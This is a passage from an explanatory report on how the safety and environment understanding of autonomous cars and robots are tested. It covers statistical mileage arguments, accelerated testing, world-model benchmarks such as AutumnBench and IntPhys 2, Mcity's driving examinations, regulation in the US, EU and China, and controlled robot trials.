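The saving comes entirely from the prior. By the same formula, an assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure, and one who starts with 95% needs none. The safety claim therefore depends on whether the 90% was justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that prior on simulation, the record of similar systems, and formal checks of a simple backup that can stop the car. That seems reasonable for a small backup whose logic engineers can verify, but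 much harder to defend for the neural networks that do the driving.

The method also requires many more miles than RAND's when failures occur. Zhao and colleagues compared the mileage needed to support a claim of a death rate 20% below the human rate after 43 deaths, the number expected if the car's true rate were exactly at that limit. RAND's approach requires 5 billion miles, while Zhao and colleagues' method requires 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. No number of failure-free miles can support a claim stricter than the design goal, because the assessor's statement gives no reason to believe the car is safer than that goal.

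An assessor can also make a smaller claim, that the cars will get through a limited period without a failure. If they do, that period becomes evidence for a claim about a longer one. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe this method, "confidence bootstrapping", which is by Bishop and colleagues and is meant for staged deployment. A claim about a few cars over a month needs far less evidence than one about a national fleet, because the few cars have fewer miles in which to fail.

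### Making danger more common

Accelerated testing is meant to yield more information per mile. Butler and Finelli considered running software faster than real time, which helps if a system receives one input a month but not if it receives ten a second, as flight controls do. Newer methods instead increase the share of dangerous situations in the test. The tester then corrects for that increase with a technique called importance sampling.

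Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the ramp robot on one crossing in 1,000, and the robot hits one in 50 of those pedestrians. The collision rate is 1/1,000 × 1/50, or 1 in 50,000 crossings. In ordinary operation, a tester would have to watch about 5 million crossings to see 100 collisions.

The tester instead makes 10,000 runs with a dummy that steps out in half of the runs. The robot hits it about 100 times. Because the dummy steps out 500 times as often as a real pedestrian, each collision counts as 1/500 of a collision. The estimate is 100 × (1/500) / 10,000, which is again 2 in 100,000. The random error is about 10% either way, so the tester gets the same precision with 1/500 as many runs.

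The correction is only as accurate as the tester's figure for how often the danger occurs. If pedestrians actually step out on one crossing in 200, the true collision rate is five times the estimate. The test also doesn't raise the frequency of dangers that nobody thought of. Suppose the robot also rolls back into a parked bicycle once in 20,000 ordinary crossings, more than twice as often as it hits a pedestrian. There is a 78% chance that this never happens in the 5,000 runs without the dummy, in which case the estimate misses most of the real risk.

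In 2023 Shuo Feng and colleagues reported in *Nature* that refining this approach made safety tests of automated cars between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. They used machine learning to train simulated drivers that made dangerous moves at the most critical moments, and tested a real car among them on a track. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, has since used accelerated testing in its driving examinations. The speed-up depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need validated simulation models or detailed data, and cite recent criticism that scenario testing lacks firm rules for when to stop and how to estimate the remaining risk.

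### Updates and changed conditions

The rule of three assumes that the machine and its surroundings stay the same, but developers update automated cars while they test them. Strictly, every update resets N to zero. Most updates are improvements, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that only long operation without a failure from the fix can rule this out.

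Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old version's driving record an assessor can count toward a new version. Suppose that version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, as in the earlier example. If the assessor is certain that version B is at least as safe, B needs no new miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is higher than A's own requirement because the assessor has strong evidence about A's design goal but only a weak belief that B is no worse than A.

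The same figures apply when a company moves an unchanged car to another city. Littlewood and Strigini found in 1993 that nobody could measure how demanding one environment was for software compared with another, so a failure rate from one environment did not carry over to another.

### Trials that are not independent

Suppose the ramp robot makes its 3,000 crossings in 30 days, at 100 a day. Ice forms on one day in 50, and on those days the robot slides into someone on almost every crossing. Its long-run collision rate is close to 2%, yet there is a 55% chance that none of the 30 days is icy and the robot has no collisions. The rule of three, applied to the crossings, would then put the upper limit on the collision rate at 0.1%. The independent trials are the days, not the crossings, so 30 days without a collision show only that fewer than about one day in ten is dangerous.

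Fleets can have the same problem. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) warns that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. A thousand cars driven for one sunny week cover many miles but are tested only in that week's weather.

### Failures that nobody records

A clean record puts an upper limit only on the rate of failures that someone would have noticed. If an operator detects half of all failures, the upper limit on the total failure rate doubles from 3/N to 6/N.

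Unreported crashes also distort the human rate. The NSC estimates that 13.1 million crashes happened in the United States in 2024, more than twice the number in police reports. They involved 23.3 million vehicles, or about 7.1 per million miles. If a car has driven 500,000 miles without a crash, however minor, the upper limit on its crash rate is slightly below the human rate. If its clean record covers only police-reported crashes, the limit is 1.8 times the human rate for those crashes. The comparison is valid only if it counts the same kinds of crashes for the car and for human drivers.

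A safety driver who takes over may prevent a crash that would otherwise have counted as a failure. Developers then reconstruct what the car would have done, but Salako and Muhammad caution that such reconstructions depend on the model used. Zhao and colleagues reject safety claims that extrapolate from a falling rate of takeovers.

Confidence in a safety claim can depend on the type of failures observed as well as their number. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. They found that an assessor who knows only the number of failures may become more confident than one who also knows their type, even when both reason conservatively. In one case, the assessor who knew the type permanently lost confidence after a single failure, while the other could regain it after enough further successes. This result depends on an extremely sceptical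 prior, in which every good monitor makes only one kind of mistake. If the prior assumes a small minimum rate for each kind, confidence can recover.

### Why testers cannot draw a representative sample

Sparrow and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government, doubt that statistical sampling can work at all for advanced autonomous systems. Such a system's behavior depends on its current inputs, memory, mission and available actions. They argue that these combine in too many ways to test even a representative sample, and that nobody knows how often each combination will occur in use, even without an enemy trying to exploit the system's weaknesses.

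The rule of three can work however many combinations there are, just as a pollster does not need a larger sample for a larger country. A robot on its normal route meets situations in their natural proportions, so nobody has to list them. The more serious difficulty is not knowing how often each situation occurs, which matters whenever testers choose the situations themselves, as in accelerated testing, or when the machine will work somewhere new. A military drone may be tested in chosen situations and then used somewhere new, against an opponent who looks for the situations it handles worst.

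Sparrow and colleagues conclude that testers must be able to see how a machine perceives, reasons and selects an action, so they can find the cause of a failure instead of only counting it. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) argue in *Trustworthy Autonomy* that testers must also understand successes, because if they cannot tell how a system reaches its decisions, they have no basis for predicting what it will do in untested situations.

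## Experiments that test environment models

A tester can find out whether the ramp robot predicts slides from the water or from the porter's warning sign by putting the sign out on a dry day or removing it on a wet one. Researchers have run many such experiments on navigation, board games, videos and simulated worlds. They take a system that does well at a familiar task, change the task or the surroundings, and check whether the system's predictions and choices change correctly. Performance usually drops, often sharply. The cause is harder to establish, because an agent with a good environment model still fails if it loses track of its position or plans badly.

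### Taxi routes and detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route was a list of turns between two of 4,580 intersections, and the networks learned to predict the next turn without seeing a map. After training, the networks produced legal routes for 96% to 99% of new pairs of intersections. For the network trained on shortest routes, 97% of the answers were the shortest route possible.

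The researchers then replaced some of that network's turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour. With detours at 1% of turns, the share of fully legal routes fell from 99% to 69%. With detours at 10% of turns, it fell to 8%. Anyone with a correct map could have found a new route every time. A network trained on random wandering still produced fully legal routes 97% of the time when half of the turns were random.

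Another test used pairs of routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same ones for each. On a scale where the true map scores 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-wandering network scored 0.50. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-wandering network's routes, and it had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. A map drawn from true routes, with random errors added at the network's error rate, looked much more like Manhattan.

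Almost every turn these networks predicted was legal, but this is a much weaker achievement than it sounds. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping track of the board.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reached a different conclusion about the random-wandering network's map. It found a highly accurate map in the network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. When the researchers changed the position encoded there to an intersection next to the destination, the network chose the turn that led to the destination.

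The network made illegal turns mainly because it lost the taxi's position on this map. The problem was worst when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination, which almost never happened in training. The signal for the current intersection then became weak, and signals for other intersections interfered with it. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal or removed the interference, illegal turns became much less likely. They also examined 146 of the paired routes and found that in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the network had encoded the correct shared intersection for both routes.

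A taxi can fail its passenger because its map is wrong or because it has lost track of its position on the map. The difference matters to developers, since more data about streets may not fix a problem with tracking position. Beckmann and colleagues' detailed analysis covers only the network that handled detours best, so it does not rule out a faulty map in the shortest-route network, which broke down after very few detours.

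### Learning a new task from a few examples

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test called an inductive bias probe, which examines how a network generalises when it learns something new. In a simple case, a token moves left or right along a line of five positions, so "right, right, left" ends in the same place as "right". The tester labels each position 0 or 1 at random, trains the network on a few labelled sequences, and checks whether it gives the same label to other sequences that end in the same place. The tester repeats this with many random labellings, and also checks that the network can give different labels to sequences that end in different places.

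A transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, and an LSTM, an older type, both predicted legal moves 100% of the time. They were also tested on giving the same label to sequences that end in the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no information, the transformer scored 0.48 and the LSTM scored 0.78.

The best-known experiment in the paper concerns gravity. The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

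F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger version with 10,000 simulated systems, Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that matched its predictions of the force's strength. They found a different one for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)).

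The test is rather difficult for the network because the planets' positions may not contain enough information to recover the whole law. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass barely affects its orbit. The comparison system that did recover the law received the masses directly. Still, three of the five formulas leave out distance, which was in the data.

Networks trained on the board game Othello suggest what such systems learn instead. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the legal next moves right. It apparently merged positions that allowed the same moves. Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations. This could be dangerous in a physical machine. A robot can start climbing a wet ramp as easily as a dry one,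 so training that rewards only the prediction of possible moves does little to teach it the difference.

### WorldTest and AutumnBench

In these experiments the researchers chose the training data. A robot that enters a new building has to collect its own, and how well it explores affects what it can learn. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, designed a procedure called WorldTest that includes exploration:

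1. The tester describes the kind of test that will follow, but not its content.
2. The agent explores an environment M without any reward. It can reset the environment to its starting state at any time, and it decides when it has seen enough.
3. The tester draws a random setting ξ and uses it to build a challenge, τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H). M′ is an altered version of the environment, R is a scoring rule and H is the number of steps allowed.
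4. The agent uses what it has learned to form a policy for the challenge.
5. The agent follows that policy in M′.
6. The tester scores only what the agent did, not its explanations or its internal workings.

The score depends only on behaviour, so the same test works for people and for programs of any design. An agent also cannot prepare by memorising a rewarded routine, because exploration brings no reward.

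AutumnBench, which Warrier and colleagues introduced in October 2025, applies this procedure to 43 small worlds. Each is a grid of coloured cells, most often 16 by 16, with its own rules. Some resemble video games, and others simulate things like plant growth. In 17 of them the same action can have different outcomes. Each world has three tasks, which makes 129 in all:

- In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a sequence with some cells hidden and picks the correct content of the last frame from six options.
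- In change detection, one rule changes at some point and the agent must identify when. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for an early one.
- In planning, the agent must bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, and can no longer reset.

The experiment compared 517 people with five AI models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People scored 90.2%, and o3 scored highest of the models at 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, later scored 39.9% overall, with 44.2% on masked frames, 19.8% on change detection and 55.8% on planning. No model has scored on any task in 12 of the worlds. AI companies have released stronger models since, so the gap between people and models may now be smaller.

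About 20 people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues set the human figure at the 80th percentile of their scores because many paid participants make little effort. This is roughly the fourth-best attempt on each problem, whereas each model had one attempt. A typical person would score below 90%.

Some of the planning tasks are easy to solve by chance. An agent that acted at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the goal 40% of the time, which makes the 55.8% result less impressive. Random guessing scores 17% on masked frames.

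The models also explored differently from people. Resets and waiting made up about a quarter of the different actions people tried, but less than 7% for each of the original five models. Claude 4 Sonnet never used a reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, a sensible way to check what caused an effect. On average, people saw 92.5% of a world's rules in operation before the test, while the models saw between 69% and 83%. Models generally scored higher in worlds where they had seen more of the rules, so part of the gap in scores probably comes from poor exploration. Another part comes from models sometimes noting that an observation contradicted a rule they had inferred, then answering by the old rule anyway.

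Warrier and colleagues built an agent with access to the exact program behind each AutumnBench world, and it still did significantly worse than people on all three tasks, partly because its planning search looked only ten steps ahead. A low score therefore does not by itself show that an agent's environment model is poor.

### Physical prediction from video

Psychologists test infants' grasp of physics by showing them impossible events, such as a ball passing through a wall, and measuring whether they look longer. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method for AI. Its 1,416 realistic simulated videos test whether models recognize that objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and do not pass through each other.

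The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Changing course is possible only with the brick and rolling straight on only without it, so a system cannot do well by treating one kind of motion as suspicious.

A majority vote of three people was right for 96.4% of the main videos, compared with 50% for guessing. The best system, Meta's video model V-JEPA 2, reached 57.5%, and the best chatbot-style model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 55.6%. On a harder set, people scored 92.4%, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% and Gemini scored 56.1%. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* keeps the answers to the harder set private, so developers cannot train on them.

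*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reported somewhat better results, but on a different measure. It trained simple classifiers to separate possible from impossible videos using the internal activations of video models. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from about 55% to 68%, depending on the model and the physical principle. Because they learned from labelled examples, these scores show what information the activations contain, not whether the models could separate the videos without the classifiers.

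Researchers often score video models by "surprise", the distance between what a model predicts and what it then observes. It is doubtful that this measures physics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each case, the ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling. Stopping is normal on the platform and impossible over the gap, but V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error for stopping in both cases, so its error depended on the motion rather than on whether the motion was possible. When the researchers set an alarm threshold and applied it to new scenes, it flagged about 69% of the normal videos.

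Models that answer questions about videos can also report what usually happens instead of what the video shows. In *From Priors to Perception*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models a video of a ball missing a row of dominoes, which stayed standing. GPT-4o reported that the dominoes fell. Another model made the same kind of mistake when asked about the whole video, but identified the gap between the ball and the dominoes when asked about a single frame. The benchmark pairs expected events with unexpected ones, and a model succeeds on a pair only if it judges both correctly. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. GPT-4o scored 31%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 33%, and the best specially trained model 46%.

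### Robot policies

Many new robots use a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a likely reason why such a network might learn little physics. The network learns what objects are from text and images, but its only training signal about how they behave is robot movements. World-action models, an alternative design, start from video prediction and learn to predict movements and future images together.

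The most direct test changes something the camera cannot see. According to *PDRVLA* (2026), an analysis by Xu found that several vision-language-action policies only weakly encode objects' physical properties and do not reliably adapt their movements when an object's mass changes. A tester could check this on any robot arm by having it lift two opaque bottles that look identical, one empty and one full. The camera images are the same until the lift starts, so any later difference in grip must come from what the arm measures during the lift.

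### What each probe can miss

These experiments use four kinds of probe. The ramp robot could face all of them:

| Probe | Test on the ramp robot | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Ask for the chance of a slide while varying the water and the sign separately | Rare dangers, and correct predictions that the robot ignores when it chooses |
| Detection of change | Make the surface smoother partway through a trial | Mistakes about the original ramp, and not knowing what the change means for the next crossing |
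| Planning after a change | Close the lift and ask for a delivery | Mistakes about places the plan avoids, and success through luck or a fixed habit |
| Reading the internals | Look for a signal that separates wet from dry | Information that has no effect on behaviour, and gaps that nobody thought to look for |

Prediction tests are the easiest to run in large numbers, but the falling-ball example shows that their scores can easily measure the wrong thing. Monitors that compare a machine's predictions with its observations during operation have the same problem.

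Change detection comes closest to what a machine needs when its surroundings shift. In AutumnBench, however, the agent knows that a rule will change and only has to say when. A delivery robot gets no warning that a ramp has been resurfaced. A fair test would include many trials in which nothing changes, to count false alarms.

Planning tests measure whether an agent acts well, which is what people ultimately care about. Like the theorems that recover probabilities from an agent's choices, they can reveal only the parts of the agent's model that affect those choices. The existing tests also change little about the environment. AutumnBench's planning tasks add a goal but keep the world's original rules, and the taxi detours moved the taxi but left every street in place. Neither shows whether an agent can learn a new rule and then plan with it.

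Examining a network's activations can locate a fault when behaviour shows only that one may exist, as it did for the taxi network, but relying on activations alone can make a network look more reliable than it is. When Beckmann and colleagues gave the taxi network longer journeys than it had trained on, they could still read the taxi's position from its activations with 99% accuracy, yet 8.5% of its routes contained an illegal turn.

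The probes are more useful together. If the robot correctly predicts a slide and still takes the ramp when a quick and safe lift is available, the fault is probably in how it chooses actions. If its activations separate wet from dry but its predictions do not, the information is lost before it reaches the predictions.

### From grids and videos to real machines

Results from one simulation do not always carry over to another. An earlier version of V-JEPA scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys videos, which have simple scenes, but 53.8% on IntPhys 2, which has realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. A real street would add other difficulties, such as dirt on the lens, delays and worn brakes.

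AutumnBench is less like operating on a street. The AI models receive each grid as a table of colour names, with no sensor noise, and can take as long as they like over each move. They can also reset the world after a mistake, whereas a robot cannot undo a collision with a person. Free exploration is hazardous for a physical machine, so it would have to happen in a simulator or with an attendant close by. The agent may then learn quirks specific to the simulator, or never see the consequences that the attendant prevents.

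Poor results may also overstate a robot's problems. The systems in AutumnBench are general-purpose models that must work out unfamiliar rules, while a delivery robot may have a map and a braking model that engineers wrote and checked. Video tests also leave out useful senses, such as hearing and a robot's ability to measure wheel slip. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) points out that the earlier surprise benchmarks are purely visual, although the sound of an impact reveals an object's shape and material.

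The experimental designs probably carry over to physical robots better than the scores do. On a real concrete ramp, a tester can change only the appearance by applying paint that is no more slippery than the concrete, and then change only the grip with a clear, slippery coating. A robot with a good model should cross the painted ramp as before and slow down on the coated one once its wheels begin to slip. Warrier and colleagues suggest extending WorldTest to robotics, but their published results are all from grid environments.

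## Driving examinations and robot trials

A painted ramp and a coated one test whether a robot understands a single hazard, but before a machine works among strangers, someone has to judge how it handles the whole job. For cars, the obvious model is the driving test, in which an examiner sets up situations that a competent driver should manage, watches what the car does and applies a pass mark. Mcity, the University of Michigan's mock town for automated vehicles, has developed this idea in the most detail. Robots have no equivalent examination, but some laboratories now borrow methods from medical trials to compare them, using a random test order and judges who do not know which software is running.

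### The Mcity tests

Mcity (2019) proposed its first examination, the ABC Test, after two fatal crashes within five days in March 2018, one involving an Uber test car and the other a Tesla on Autopilot. The name stood for accelerated evaluation, behaviour competence and corner cases (The University Record). By November 2023 Mcity had a two-part programme, and researchers were using it to test a shuttle identical to those due to carry passengers in Detroit (University of Michigan, *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity*, 2023).

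In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) described both parts and tried them on Autoware.Universe, open-source software for Level 4 driving. The first part, the Driver Licensing Test, has 14 short scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Together they represent 71.5% of crashes in the kind of urban driving being tested.

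To turn a scenario into test cases, the researchers first measured how it happens in real traffic. For cut-ins, they took 11,701 examples from recorded driving and described each by the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds. They then calculated how hard the tested car would have to brake to avoid a collision, and compared this with how hard people braked in the recordings. A case is high-risk if it requires harder braking than 99% of the human responses, and low-risk if it requires harder braking than 20% to 90% of them. The researchers dropped cases that require almost no reaction and cases beyond observed human ability. They divided the rest into a grid, finer where the risk is high, and tested the centre of each cell.

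The car attempts every case three times. A collision in any run fails the case, and with it the scenario and the whole test. The 14 scenarios produced 723 cases, or 2,169 runs. A car with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision on each run would fail the test 89% of the time. A serious weakness confined to one case is easier to miss, because a car that crashes in that case one time in five still has a 51% chance of completing all three runs without a collision.

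Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. It avoided a collision in all 50 cases with a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but failed 26 of the 33 in which the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. In one of these, which was classed as low-risk, the pedestrian started 14.7 metres away and the car braked late and weakly. It also failed all 51 cases in which an oncoming car drifted into its lane. Its overall success rate of 69% would not have revealed either weakness.

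An earlier trial, using the older Autoware.ai, had gone better. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Behavioral Competence of an Automated Vehicle*, Wang, Rahimi and colleagues (2024) combined the licensing test with another assessment method and called the results promising. A claim that software "did well on the Mcity test" therefore means little without the software version and the pass rule.

In the Driving Intelligence Test, the car drives laps of a simulated Mcity with no fixed scenarios. The simulated human drivers around it occasionally fail to notice a traffic light or another vehicle. Liu and colleagues set the frequency of these lapses so that the simulated drivers would crash about as often as real ones. The simulated rate was 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. They also used accelerated testing, which makes dangerous moves more common and then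 corrects the results to account for this. The test produces a crash rate rather than a pass or a fail, so a regulator would still have to decide what rate to accept.

In about 3,500 simulated laps, Autoware.Universe had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human average. This may overstate the gap somewhat, because the simulation counted impacts at under 5 miles per hour, many of which are probably missing from official records. But the software's crash rate was still over 400 times the human rate when unreported crashes were included in the human figure, which was about 7.1 vehicles per million miles.

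This driver crashes about once every 330 miles, so ordinary simulated traffic would also have shown that it is unsafe. A car that crashes about as rarely as human drivers do would be harder to test, because small errors in the simulated traffic could then determine the result. Matching Michigan's crash rate shows that the simulated people crash about as often as real ones. It does not show that they would react realistically to a driverless car that stops for no visible reason.

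Autoware.Universe sometimes stopped for no visible reason. At one junction it had a green light but waited for a car facing a red one, because the software that predicts other vehicles' movements did not account for traffic lights. The car had passed all 40 cases of the licensing test's traffic-light scenario, which did not reveal this fault in its environment model. In a small roundabout, the software got stuck when another vehicle edged in at a particular relative position. The developers fixed that bug after the researchers reported it.

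Two simplifications probably inflated the software's results. Liu and colleagues left out laps in which the car got stuck, and they gave the software the true positions of surrounding road users instead of making it detect them. A test that supplies the correct positions cannot find perception faults like that of the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. According to Mcity, the car classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and finally as a bicycle, and decided to brake only 1.3 seconds before the impact.

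On a track, a car has to use its own sensors. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving, a feature that requires a supervising driver, against a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms. The car passed all ten cases, which were drawn from two of the scenarios. The researchers meant this only as a demonstration. Ten successes are weak evidence because, even if the trials were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 26%.

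### A national test for the United States

Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, wants the federal government to require automated cars to pass a driving test before they use public roads. Krisher (2024) reported his reasons in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the government investigates only after serious incidents. Liu argued that a test of basic skills, such as turning left without a green arrow or yielding to a small pedestrian, would keep the worst systems off the road, though he accepted that it could not prevent every crash. He also argued that companies ready for large-scale deployment would pass easily and then meet less resistance from cities.

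Liu and his colleague Greg McGuire gave more detail in The Hill's *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver’s test*. By then the licensing test included about 50 separate tests and hundreds of driving scenarios, and several commercial systems had shown deficiencies that their makers needed to correct. Under their plan, manufacturers would pass the tests and then certify themselves. Either the industry or third parties could run the tests, so a company might still test its own vehicles.

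In February 2026, Liu made a more modest request to Congress, asking it to fund research on third-party assessment in a programme that "would not regulate technology" (Mcity, 2026).

CleanTechnica's *House hearing on motor vehicle safety takeaways* (2025) quotes an association of automated vehicle companies in favour of a federal rule with a core set of behavioural tests. It also reports that road safety advocates called for a "vision test", a minimum standard for detecting and identifying people on the road. Such a test would cover the skill that Mcity's simulations left out. In July 2026 the Trump administration was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave in traffic, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

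### Outside examiners in Europe and China

The European Union already requires a government approval authority to conduct or witness a minimum set of tests for fully automated vehicles. These include a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h and another vehicle cutting in. Some of the tests check for excessive caution, such as braking hard for a manhole lid or a small branch. Simulation can add to the physical tests but cannot replace them. The authority also reviews the manufacturer's hazard analysis, checks how the car reacts to faults in its own components, and requires a certified safety management system.

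Even so, the examiner depends on the manufacturer for part of the standard. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers cars that park themselves, the authority sets the pass criteria and can demand extra scenarios. But the manufacturer specifies the size of the "smallest relevant object", which many of the tests place in the car's path, including at the top and bottom of ramps.

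China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect a year later. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a car must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver. Reviewers audit the company's safety documents and assess its ability to manage safety. A third party then runs confirmatory tests in simulation, on a proving ground and on roads.

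### What an examiner can assume about a person

Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, explains why a driving test suits people better than machines in Safe Autonomy's *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020). A human test can be short because the examiner already knows a good deal about the candidate. The candidate is at least 16, can see well enough with the right glasses, and usually notices when a situation is confusing and becomes more careful. The examiner therefore tests a few skills and assumes the rest. A 12-year-old who drives perfectly does not get a licence because the age limit is a proxy for maturity, which the test does not measure, and the age of software provides no similar assurance.

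Autoware.Universe succeeded in all the crosswalk cases and failed most of the others. An examiner who sees a human driver stop for someone at a crosswalk can reasonably assume that the driver would also stop for someone a few metres further along, but the crosswalk results don't justify that assumption about the software.

Koopman accepts road tests as a check of basic skills, and a car that fails one clearly has a problem. He would also want evidence of rigorous engineering, which he compares to the age requirement for human drivers. Testing then checks that the design process worked as intended. He points out that nobody decides whether an aircraft is safe by flying it around to see if it crashes.

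Mcity's test addresses part of this objection because it is far longer than a human driving test and stages emergencies that no learner faces. But its 14 published scenarios omit burst tyres and brake failure, both of which Koopman mentions. The European and Chinese schemes come closer to what he wants because they examine the company as well as the car. A pass could also grant only the first stage of a graduated licence, so that an examiner's error would put fewer people at risk.

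### Tuning to the test

A developer who knows the scenarios can also adjust a car to pass them without making it safer anywhere else. Suppose the makers of the ramp robot learn that its trial will use a particular ramp. They could program a slower approach for that ramp alone, and the robot would pass while still sliding on other ramps.

The usual remedy is to keep the exact test secret or choose it at random. European authorities select the combinations of speed, position and road curvature, and can add scenarios from anywhere in the vehicle's operational domain. In April 2026 SAE proposed giving assessors a similar power under the worldwide rules being discussed at UNECE. Assessors could ask for evidence on situations missing from the manufacturer's tests, and vary those already tested, including at and beyond the limits of the operational domain.

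Mcity says its licensing test generates scenarios at random, but the published study used fixed points on a grid. A developer with the same data could work out those points. The Driving Intelligence Test is harder to prepare for because its traffic is random, so no two laps are the same.

Randomness does not remove the problem entirely. The traffic simulator behind Mcity's test is open source, so a developer can train a car in it for as long as they like. This teaches the car to drive if the simulated drivers behave like real ones, but if they have quirks, the car may learn to rely on those quirks. Secret scenarios also become less secret over time, since a failure report detailed enough to help a developer fix a fault also reveals what the examiner tested.

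Taking a test repeatedly is a simpler way to beat it. The car with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision per run has an 11% chance of passing the licensing test on a single try, but about a 70% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. An examiner should therefore record every attempt, including those a manufacturer makes privately.

### Controlled trials of robots

Most robot trials compare two control programs, or policies, instead of applying a pass mark. These comparisons are easily biased. If a tester runs the ramp robot's old software on a wet Monday and its new software on a dry Tuesday, the new software will look better even if the two are identical. A tester who hopes the new version will win may also place the robot a little more carefully before its runs, or count a doubtful crossing as a success.

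The Toyota Research Institute (2025) guarded against both problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. A large behaviour model is a single network that learns many handling tasks from human demonstrations. The researchers tested whether a network that first learned many tasks and then practised one would do that task better than a network trained on it alone. They ran the networks in random order, and the robots' operators did not know which one was in control. The study included about 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation.

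The broadly trained networks were generally more successful and coped better with changed conditions. They also learned new tasks from a fraction of the demonstrations. This is good evidence about a training method, but it does not show that either kind of network is reliable enough to work alone.

The researchers also warned that many studies of robot learning may be measuring statistical noise. If a robot succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 49% to 94%, which includes both poor and excellent performance. The institute typically used 50 real trials for each policy on each task, and 40 successes in 50 trials narrow the interval to 67% to 89%. A tester needs about 200 trials of each robot to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time. With 50 trials of each, the chance is only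 about 30%.

A single laboratory also has a limited number of rooms, objects and ideas for tasks. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread the testing over seven academic institutions with the same type of robot arm. Evaluators chose their own tasks and surroundings, ran two policies without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. More than 600 of these comparisons produced a ranking of seven policies that was more accurate than the rankings from conventional tests at a single site.

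The method makes tuning difficult because developers can't know in advance which tasks the evaluators will invent. But a ranking doesn't show whether a policy is good enough to work unsupervised. A policy that succeeds 20% of the time will rank above one that succeeds 10% of the time, though neither should work without supervision. The mix of tasks the evaluators choose may also differ from the mix in a particular kitchen or warehouse.

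### Whether simulators predict real results

Real trials are slow because someone has to reset the objects after each one, so developers would like to do most of their testing in simulation. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built simulated copies of common test set-ups and matched the camera images and arm movements to the real ones. Policies that did well in the simulator also tended to do well on the real robots.

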